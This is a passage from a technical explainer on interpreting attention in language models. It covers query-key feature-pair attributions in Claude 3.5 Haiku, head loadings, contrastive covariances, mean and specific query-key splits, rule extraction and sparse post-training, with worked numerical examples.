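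The sentence about Marie and Pierre can serve as an example again, with invented numbers. At "she", the feature "female pronoun" has an activation of 2 and "pronoun" has an activation of 1. At "Marie", "woman's name" has an activation of 1 and "person's name" has an activation of 2. "Pierre" has the same activations, but with "man's name" in place of "woman's name". If the head's weights give the pair "female pronoun" and "woman's name" a strength of 0.6, this pair adds 2 × 1 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the score for "Marie".

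| Feature at "she" | Feature at the name | Score for "Marie" | Score for "Pierre" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female pronoun | Woman's or man's name | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Female pronoun | Person's name | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Pronoun | Woman's or man's name | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Pronoun | Person's name | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bias and error terms | | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The totals are the two-token head's two scores, which give "Marie" an attention weight of 0.881. The largest term includes the feature that marks "Marie" as a woman's name, which might receive no relevance if attention is frozen.

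Assigning credit to pairs avoids some of the conventions that other methods need, such as a rule for dividing a match between the query and the key. The feature-pair terms also do not depend on the coordinates chosen for queries and keys, and adding one vector to all keys affects only the terms that contain the key-side bias. The terms do depend on the dictionary, since a different SAE would give different features and therefore different pairs.

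Many models normalise a token's vector before they compute its query and key. Kamath and colleagues replace this step with a linear approximation and add any resulting constant to the bias. Holding the normalisation's divisor at the value recorded for a prompt keeps the sum exact on that prompt, but leaves out any influence a feature has by changing the divisor.

They describe the method for attention without rotary encoding and expect it to extend to all the common variants. With rotary encoding, W_Q R_{m−n} W_Kᵀ replaces W, and the expansion works as before for any two positions. But the strength of a feature pair then depends on the distance between the tokens. Suppose both features point along the first entry of a rotary pair that turns by 30 degrees per token. Their strength is proportional to 1 at distance zero, 0.5 at distance two and −0.5 at distance four. The sum doesn't separate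 the match in meaning from the effect of distance.

With 100 active features at each token, one score has 10,000 feature-pair terms, so the researchers sort them by size and read the largest. They can also add up all the terms that share a feature. In the example, "female pronoun" contributes 1.4 in total to the score for "Marie".

### Finding the heads that matter

A model has many heads, and most of them are irrelevant to any given step. Kamath and colleagues therefore compute how much each head contributed to each edge of the attribution graph, which they call its head loading. For an edge from feature s at one token to feature t in the next layer at another token, the loading of a head is

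loading = a_s a_t · (v_s W_V W_O v_tᵀ) · A_ts

The source and target features have activations a_s and a_t and directions v_s and v_t. W_V and W_O are the head's value and output weights, and A_ts is the attention weight from the target's token to the source's token. Suppose the activations are 2 and 1, and the bracketed term is 0.5 for each of two heads. If one head attends to the source's token with a weight of 0.9 and the other with a weight of 0.1, their loadings are 0.9 and 0.1.

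The loading covers the value path and treats the attention weight as fixed. The QK attributions explain the score behind that weight. To trace a step, a researcher picks an edge between two tokens, finds the heads with the highest loadings, and reads those heads' feature pairs.

The formula works only if the edge spans a single layer. In a graph built with transcoders, two features can be many layers apart, and the influence can pass through any head or the skip connection at each layer in between. With 16 heads per layer and ten layers, there are 17¹⁰ routes, or about two trillion, even without counting routes through other tokens. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

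Kamath and colleagues cut these routes by placing features at every layer. They tried three methods, one of which was to train SAEs on the outputs of attention layers. Another was to replace those layers with multi-token transcoders, which Jermyn and colleagues had developed. A multi-token transcoder's features move between tokens along weighted combinations of the original heads' attention patterns. With both methods, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

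They adopted the third option, which was to train SAEs on the token vectors themselves and compute gradients between features in adjacent layers. Several heads in the same layer can still contribute to an edge in parallel, but no edge passes through a chain of heads. The drawback is that an edge can now pass through a feed-forward layer, which the graph no longer treats as linear. The gradient describes that layer only near its current input, so these parts of the graph may apply poorly to other prompts.

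### Four cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the new analysis finds a small set of heads that carry the name to the second "Aunt". Their feature pairs combine a search for any name with a search for the names of aunts and uncles.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with high loadings between the two tokens, roughly 3% to 10% of heads. They rescaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the query-key path of those heads. When they removed the features, Haiku stopped copying and predicted generic names for an aunt.

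This search works only if the token "Sally" already contains the information that "Aunt" came before it. The attributions point to another group of heads, in which a query feature for first names matches a key feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". These heads write a feature meaning that the previous token was "Aunt". The account leaves out position, although in a text with several titles and names, "Sally" would need to match the most recent title.

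A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows why a single feature pair rarely explains the whole score. After the second "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". A query feature for "Mary" matches a key feature for the token after "Mary", and a query feature for the name of an aunt or uncle matches a key feature for the same concept. Pairing the query feature from one match with the key feature from the other adds little to the score. The query-side bias also matches key features for names in general, so these heads tend to attend to names whatever the query token is.

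In the second case, Haiku completes the French sentence "Le contraire de 'petit' est" with "grand". The old graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large" but did not explain the reversal. A limited group of heads carries these edges. Weakening the "opposite" features on the query side made the model predict "petit" or near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Weakening the "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. These experiments show that the heads need the "opposite" features to attend as they do, but do not test how the heads turn "small" into "large", which happens on the value path.

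For the question about the end of the Second World War, the method supplies part of the missing explanation. The heads that carry the answer B have a general tendency to attend to content that the model has marked as correct. This tendency comes from the query-side bias and strengthens when the query contains features for answering a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features in the keys of option B, and in two more experiments they also added these features to the keys of option A or C. They report that the resulting changes in the model's answer support the mechanism.

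The model must still determine that 1945 is correct. The graph suggests that it combines features for 1945 with features for the end of the war, but error nodes hide the connections between the tokens. The experiments also show only that the "correct answer" features have an effect on this prompt, so they do not rule out the objection that these features cannot be the only mechanism for multiple choice.

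In the fourth case, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Two groups of heads compare the stated colour with the fruit directly. In the "concordance" heads, yellow on the query side and banana on the key side raise the attention score, while red and banana lower it. The "discordance" heads do the reverse. Each group passes on a different signal when it attends to "banana", one leading to "Yes" and the other to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this.

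Kamath and colleagues intervened on the yellow prompt by strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature in the query-side input to both groups of heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No" even at moderate strengths. In other experiments, scaling the output of a single head was enough to change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took larger interventions than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. They suggest this may be because several checks must succeed for the model to answer "Yes", while one strong contradiction is enough for it to answer "No".

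The same heads also distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. At "23", a query feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interacts with the key features for 5 or 6, with opposite signs in the concordance and discordance heads. The eigenvalues of W_Q W_Kᵀ support the distinction between the two groups without using the feature dictionary, since they are mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads. A direction with a positive eigenvalue raises the score when it is present at both tokens, and one with a negative eigenvalue lowers it.

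### How much the interventions support the pairs

Even a dictionary of random directions would give terms that add up exactly to the score, because the error terms would make up the difference. The exact sum is therefore no evidence that the features are the right ones. The evidence for the features comes from the interventions, in which the softmax computes new attention weights, unlike in the earlier experiments on attribution graphs. The "Aunt Sally" result is also specific, since the model stopped producing the name from the text but still produced a plausible name for an aunt.

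However, the researchers had to change many heads at once. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", heads in later layers compensate by attending to it instead. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. The result supports the feature's role across a group of heads, but does not confirm the list of feature pairs for any one head.

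The interventions also tested features that the researchers had picked from the top of the lists. They did not test whether the size of a term predicts how much the feature pair matters. It may not, because the softmax makes the effect of removing a term depend on the gap between the scores. In the two-token head, removing the pair worth 1.2 lowers the first attention weight from 0.881 to 0.690. If the two scores were 10 and 0, removing the same amount would lower the weight only from 0.99995 to 0.99985.

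Errors do more damage in a product than in a sum. Suppose the features account for 1.6 of a query of 2 and 0.8 of a key of 1, which is 80% of each. They then explain 1.28 of the score of 2, or 64%. A list of the largest feature pairs can look convincing even when more than a third of the score is in terms that nobody can interpret. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), which needs no feature dictionary, plots the unexplained part of each score next to the explained parts.

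### Competition between scores

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not directly explain the attention pattern, since a head may attend to one token only because the others score lower. In the table, the pairs with "person's name" contribute 0.7 of the score of 2.0 for "Marie". They also add 0.7 to the score for "Pierre", so they raise the scores of both names relative to other words but don't change the difference between the two.

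The choice depends on the difference between the scores, because

log(A_1 / A_2) = S_1 − S_2

The difference is 2.0, of which 1.2 comes from the match between "female pronoun" and "woman's name", and 0.8 comes from the mismatch between "female pronoun" and "man's name". A researcher who looked only at the token the head attends to would miss the contribution from the mismatch.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) had already decomposed such a difference to explain why one head attends to one name in a sentence rather than another. It subtracts the second name's key-side vector from the first's and expands the result as one would a single score. Its terms come from the outputs of earlier layers and heads rather than from SAE features, but the same subtraction works for features. The resulting sum exactly explains the ratio between two attention weights. In a thousand-token context, though, each token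 can be compared with 999 others, and no single sum of this kind covers all those comparisons.

Without normalisation or rotary encoding, a term that combines a query feature with the key-side bias is the same for every key, so the softmax cancels it and it cannot affect attention. Terms that combine the query-side bias with a key feature do not cancel, and they produce Haiku's general tendency to attend to names and correct answers.

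The method provides terms for every token, including negative ones, but the researchers have no automatic way to find the negative terms that mattered, so they have to look for them by hand. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) give an example that such a search could miss, where a head could attend to one kind of token if it is present and otherwise to another, by giving the first kind higher scores. They write that any such logic would be "invisible to us" because they have so far studied one query and one key at a time.

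### The same method on other texts

Kamath and colleagues present their cases as first attempts. They name each head after its role on a particular prompt but don't expect that to be its only role. Luger and colleagues built an interactive tool for examining heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku on ordinary text, which shows QK attributions for any pair of tokens. In some cases the attributions explain attention that the words alone do not. For example, one head attends from the end of "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". The largest term in that attention score pairs a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound.

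The head that selects answers in multiple-choice questions has a broader role. None of the examples on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. In text about sentiment and in dialogue, its key features also mark content as relevant, and its query features indicate that the model is about to produce such content. The specific features vary with the kind of text. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one general function, but they have no description precise enough to test on every example.

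A correct list of feature pairs can still suggest a wrong rule, as happened with another head. The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. The attributions pair a key feature for the token "1" with a query feature for the three digits that follow, and this pairing would fit any year in that range. But when the researchers put each year in turn into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed.

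They also used the method to explain a link that looked meaningless. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a", with an attention weight of 0.87. The largest term paired an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had copied the Zambian feature there from the name of a Zambian charity. Tests on controlled sentences had suggested that the head links places that do not belong together. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08, as this account predicts. But when each of the other 51 African countries replaced "Ivory Coast", the median weight was 0.27, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the original 0.87.

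### Earlier uses and open models

Feature-pair decompositions predate the work on Haiku. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applied one to Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on the moves of a board game. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) combined SAEs with transcoders and identified features crucial to an attention score. Kamath and colleagues consider their method closest to that of a study of sentences like the one about Michael and Jessica. The researchers in that study took the important heads from an earlier manual analysis, whereas head loadings identify them by calculation.

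Other work looks for feature pairs that hold across prompts. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* uses separate dictionaries for the query and key sides and computes the strength of every pair in every head. According to the paper, most pairs probably add only noise that has no real effect after the softmax. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes feature interactions as readable rules, in which one feature followed later by another makes an output feature more or less likely. Unlike a list of terms for one prompt, these rules can be tested on new text.

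*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces the number of heads and token pairs to examine by training the model further until its attention is sparse. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads were enough in the sparse version of GPT-2, compared with more than forty in the original. On average, covering 90% of the attribution took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key tokens. However, the analysis explains the retrained model, and the original may reach the same answer in a different way.

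Evidence from open models is still limited. In August 2025, a joint report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues across five organisations noted that nobody had yet reproduced the attention extension on an open model. Luger and colleagues have since released their tool's interface with a demonstration on Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google. Users have to write their own code to compute attributions for other models.

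The nearest open counterpart comes from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, a page on the feature-exploration website Neuronpedia, presents the team's graphs for the language model Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs contain transcoders and Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention) units, which replace the model's attention heads. For each Lorsa unit, Neuronpedia lists the features and feature pairs that contributed most to its attention score. But as Luger and colleagues point out, Lorsa learns new query and key weights. The feature pairs therefore explain the replacement's scores, which may not match those of any head in the original model.

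## Can the query-key space be split into simpler parts?

Feature pairs account for an attention score exactly, but they are numerous and change with the dictionary. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* uses a dictionary of 24,576 features for GPT-2 small, which gives each head about 604 million possible pairs. But each query and key in that model has only 64 entries, so the matrix of pair strengths for a head has rank at most 64. A much shorter description may therefore exist.

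### Comparing keys that match with keys that don't

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks for such a description without a dictionary. The researcher picks a feature, such as the gender of a name, and collects many queries with two kinds of key. One key matches the query on this feature and the other does not, while other properties stay the same as far as possible. Multiplying every entry of a query by every entry of a key gives a table, qᵀk. The researcher averages these tables for each kind of key and subtracts:

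ΔC = average of qᵀk (feature matches) − average of qᵀk (feature differs)

Anything that the query and key share for other reasons appears in both averages and cancels.

In the sentence about Marie and Pierre, suppose the first entry of the query is 1 for "she" and −1 for "he", and the first entry of the key is 1 for a woman's name and −1 for a man's. The second entry is always 1, because all these words refer to people. If "she" and "he" are equally common, the averages are

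[[1, 0], [0, 1]] for matching keys and [[−1, 0], [0, 1]] for the others,

so ΔC is [[2, 0], [0, 0]]. Only the match in gender remains.

In a real head, a feature lies along directions that mix many entries. A singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts ordered by size, finds these directions. Each part pairs one direction in query space with one in key space. The feature's estimated dimension is the number of parts needed to cover 99% of the sum of the matrix's squared entries.

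The method was first tested on small attention heads for which the right answer was known. Each of 16 tokens contained two hidden variables and one of ten labels. A further token contained the same two variables as one of the 16, encoded differently, and the head had to find the matching token and output its label. As long as the two variables fit into the head's queries and keys, the method recovered the correct dimension of each.

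The researchers then swapped the parts of two tokens' keys that lay in the recovered subspaces. Swapping both variables moved all the attention from the correct token to the other one, whereas swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less. The random-subspace control becomes uninformative when the variables' subspaces take up nearly all of the head's dimensions, because a random swap then exchanges almost the whole key.

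When the variables did not fit, the head stored them in overlapping directions, and the method no longer recovered their dimensions. Even when they did fit, heads trained on continuous variables handled each coordinate separately, although the researchers had defined several coordinates as one variable. So the method finds the feature the researcher chose to look for, which may not be the unit the head uses.

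The researchers studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B that pick out items of a requested category from a list. In Llama, each of five categories, including fruits and vehicles, took up a single dimension. Swapping two keys' components in these five dimensions moved attention from an item in the requested category to one outside it, much more effectively than a random swap. Some attention stayed on the original item, so these heads must also use other features.

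A second experiment used prompts that describe nine objects in nine boxes and ask where one object is. Earlier work had found that models can look up the box by order (the second object is in the second box) or by the object's identity. To isolate order, the researchers compared the box at the queried object's place in the list with the other boxes. To isolate identity, they changed the object in the question and compared the original correct box with the new correct box.

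Order usually took two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Swapping either part of the keys moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Random swaps had almost no effect. The order subspace also worked for objects not queried during its construction.

Projecting the query onto these subspaces divides each attention score into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder. In one example, the order part wrongly favoured one box and the identity part wrongly favoured another. These mistakes are hard to see in the final attention weights. The remainder is the part of the score that the two features don't explain. To reduce it, researchers have to guess which other features to contrast.

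### Separating a head's habits from its response to a text

Some of a head's attention depends little on the text it is processing. For example, the head may favour recent tokens or attend to names regardless of the query. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) separates this attention from the response to a particular text. The method averages the model's activations at each position over a dataset. A crosscoder, a feature dictionary trained on several layers at once, then describes how the activations on one text differ from the average.

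This divides each query into a mean part q̄ and a specific part q̃, and each key likewise, so the score has four terms:

S_ij = (q̄_i k̄_jᵀ + q̄_i k̃_jᵀ + q̃_i k̄_jᵀ + q̃_i k̃_jᵀ) / √d_k

For the two-token head, suppose the average query is 1.5 and the average key is 0.4 at both positions. The query of 2 then has a specific part of 0.5, and the keys of 1 and 0 have specific parts of 0.6 and −0.4.

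| Term | First score | Second score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean query, mean key | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Mean query, specific key | 0.9 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| Specific query, mean key | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Specific query, specific key | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Most of the preference for the first token, 1.5 out of 2.0, would remain with an average query. In a real model the average key varies with position, so the first term shows whether the head prefers nearby tokens. The third term is usually almost the same for every key, in which case the softmax cancels it.

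Only the last term needs feature pairs. The strength of a pair does not depend on the text, so a researcher can compute all the strengths once and reuse them. The paper's main crosscoder has 1,536 features, which gives about 2.4 million strengths per head. On an example text, one pair of active features was much stronger than any other, which suggests that a short list of pairs might be enough.

The evidence is preliminary. It consists of plots for example texts, and the paper mainly studies a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Nobody altered the features to see whether the attention changed. The larger aim is to use an explanation of a model's mechanism to prove how well the model performs, but the paper does not yet contain a complete proof for attention.

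### From feature pairs to rules

Even a short list of strong pairs doesn't show what a head does after a match. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* therefore includes the head's output in its rules. It trains a dictionary of 2,048 features on the output of every head in GPT-2 small. A rule pairs a query feature with a key feature that it attends to and that raises an output feature through the values. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely.

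To find the rules for one output feature, the researchers take the 100 key features that raise it most. For each key feature, they take the 100 query features that match it best, which gives 10,000 candidate pairs. They rank the pairs by their weights or by a gradient, which estimates how much each pair affects the output feature on a small set of texts.

They then checked if the rules could predict whether each of 100 random features per head would be active in texts not used to select the rules. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, though the predictions were worse in later layers. But the test was lenient, because the positive examples were the texts on which a feature was most active, and the negative ones were random texts where it was inactive. Few random texts resemble the positive examples, so a rule that is too broad seldom fails such a test.

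Explaining some features also requires rules about what is absent. One output feature responds to "com" after "://", as in a web address, but responds more weakly if "twitter" also appears. The query feature for "com" matches "twitter" more strongly than "://" (0.097 against 0.079), but the value of "twitter" has almost no direct effect on the output feature (−0.007, against 0.119 for "://"). So "twitter" weakens the output feature mainly by taking attention away from "://", and an explanation with frozen attention would miss this effect.

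The paper says in one place that over a quarter of the features in the first layer are of this kind, and in another that over a third are. To test the effect, the researchers added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of suitable texts. The output feature weakened as they added more copies. Any extra word takes some attention, though, so only a comparison with neutral words could show how much of the drop came from the distractor's match with the query.

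Other heads appear to count occurrences. For example, one feature in the first layer responds more strongly when "games" occurs several times, which cannot be described by a rule that checks only whether a pair is present.

The search for rules assumes that the features that raise the output also attract attention. According to the paper, this assumption can fail. A head might attend to the previous token because of its position, then pass on the information that the token is an adjective. The "adjective" feature would then affect the output but not the attention score.

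The paper does not measure how often this happens, but the rhyming head in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a real example. The head attends to the line break after "dream" because of the rhyme, but Luger and colleagues found that it mainly carries over the information that the token is a line break, which makes another line break more likely. A search that started from the output could therefore find the line break but miss the rhyme.

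### Retraining the model to attend to less

Researchers can also simplify the model instead of its explanation. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* adds a gate to every attention weight. The gate G_ij is either 0 or 1, and it opens at random with a probability that depends on the query and key:

P(G_ij = 1) = σ(q_i · k_j),  o_i = Σ_j G_ij A_ij v_j

Here σ is the sigmoid function. Further training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction error close to a chosen target.

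| Model | Error before | Target error | Links left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

The final errors were within 0.01 of their targets. Since the error is on a logarithmic scale, the targets correspond to a rise of about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo in perplexity, a standard measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. The method therefore makes the models' predictions slightly worse, although the paper describes it as not sacrificing performance. OLMo largely kept its scores on a range of benchmarks.

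The training texts were only 64 tokens long for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. In a preliminary experiment with a context of 8,192 tokens, a sparse version of Llama 3.2 1B retrieved hidden information about as accurately as the dense version (91.9% against 91.8% on one task, and 92.2% against 92.5% on another).

The gates allow a head to attend to nothing, which a softmax alone does not allow. In the original GPT-2, much of the attention in later layers goes to the start token, but in the sparse version this token receives almost none from the sixth layer onwards.

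The sparse models also have smaller circuits. Explaining 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right letter when it copies a sequence took 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse version. In four other comparisons across tasks and models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links between tokens.

For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", an attribution graph of the sparse GPT-2 connects a group of features for "large" directly to the output "small". Five query-key pairs, each in a different late head, account for 80% of the attribution between these features and the output. All five attend from the last token to "large", so a researcher can compare them. The queries depend mainly on features for words in quotation marks, and the keys on features for "large" and "opposite".

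The paper describes this as consistent with what Kamath and colleagues found in Haiku. But in their experiments on a similar French prompt, the "opposite" features were on the query side, whereas in the sparse GPT-2 they are on the key side, so the two models may organise the same step differently. Also, the 80% is a share of an attribution calculated with attention frozen, not the measured effect of breaking the five matches.

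The five pairs also don't show how the original GPT-2 solved the task. On two tasks, the most important heads in the sparse and original versions overlapped by about 40% to 50%. On ordinary text, the strongest links in corresponding heads overlapped by only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. The researchers expected such differences because they wanted the model to reorganise its computation rather than preserve the original circuit.

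### One head on many texts

A simple description of an attention head can work on one dataset and still be a poor description of the head. Previous research had studied one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku for its role in measuring the length of a line of text. Luger and colleagues used their tool HeadVis to examine the head on ordinary text and found that it also links the two tokens of a year and connects later parts of a long word to earlier ones.

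Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, separated the three behaviours in the head's queries, keys and outputs. Luger and colleagues treat the resulting plots as a source of hypotheses, because the data can vary a lot along a direction without affecting the attention score. A more direct test would be to replace the head with one head for each behaviour and check whether together they reproduce the original.

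For the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions, the same analysis showed one continuous cloud instead of separate clusters. Features for different kinds of relevant content are nearly at right angles in the token vectors, but W_K maps them to similar keys. This is one reason Luger and colleagues suspect that the head has a single general function, though they have examined only a handful of examples.

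Their last case is the head with the puzzling link between "Ivory" and "a". They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five is foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the other four.

This happens because a country's query points partly away from the keys of its own cities. After subtracting the averages, their mean cosine similarity was −0.47, compared with 0.01 for the keys of other cities. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, from −1 to 1.) Countries and their own cities had a similarity of 0.17 before W_Q and W_K were applied, so the head changes the similarity from positive to negative.

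However, the pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. Some of the texts that activated the head had nothing to do with places, and in others the head linked places in the same region. So the rule, which was right for 98% of the constructed sentences, describes only part of what the head does.

### Are the parts unique?

Contrastive covariances do not require choosing a dictionary, but they still depend on the coordinates used for queries and keys. The method measures how much a feature adds to a score by projecting the query orthogonally onto the feature's subspace, and a change of basis that leaves every score the same can change which directions are orthogonal.

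Suppose the query is (2, 1), the key is (1, 1), and the feature lies along the first entry of the query. Ignoring the division by √d_k, it contributes 2 to the score of 3. Now apply the change of basis

M = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]

The query becomes (2, 3), the key (0, 1), and the feature's direction (1, 1). The score is still 3, but projecting the query onto the feature's direction gives (2.5, 2.5), so the feature now contributes 2.5. Rotary encoding rules out this M, but each rotary pair can still stretch by a different amount, which can shift the shares in the same way. The shares also depend on the order of the projections, since any overlap between two subspaces is counted toward whichever one the researcher removes first.

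The split into mean and specific parts avoids this problem because a change of basis doesn't alter any of its four products, but the split does depend on the dataset. If the average query in the two-token head were 0.5 instead of 1.5, it would account for only 0.5 of the difference between the scores, and the specific match would account for 1.5. Dividing the specific match into feature pairs makes the result depend on a dictionary again, and the extracted rules depend on one too.

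Sparse post-training removes one ambiguity. In an ordinary head, adding the same amount to all the scores does not change the attention weights, so only the differences between scores matter. In the sparse model, the level of each score matters too, because each gate's probability of opening depends on its own score. Adding 1 to both scores in the two-token head, for example, raises these probabilities from 0.88 and 0.50 to 0.95 and 0.73.

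For the heads in HeadVis, the sign of the match between a country's query and a city's key is the same in all coordinates, because it depends only on their product. The angle between two keys can change with the choice of coordinates, so the similar keys in the answer-selecting head are weaker evidence of a single function.

### Interventions and other texts

The methods also differ in what their researchers altered and on which texts they tested the result.

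| Method | What the researchers changed | Where they tested the result |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariances | Parts of two keys | 1,000 test prompts per task, built from templates |
| Mean and specific parts | Nothing | Example texts |
| Extracted rules | Distracting words, first layer only | Texts from the web |
| Sparse post-training | Heads and links between tokens | Template prompts, with overlap measured on web text |
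| HeadVis | Names of countries in a text | Constructed sentences and ordinary text |

The swaps in contrastive covariances are the most direct test of a match between queries and keys. They change only the proposed part of each key, and the softmax then computes new weights. The experiment compares the result with random changes of the same size. It measures where the attention goes, but not whether the model then names a different box.

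The prompts also all had the same form. A subspace that encodes order in a list of boxes may have a broader function on ordinary text, as the head that selects answers does. To find out, researchers could search ordinary text for queries and keys that align in the same two or three dimensions and repeat the swaps on that text.
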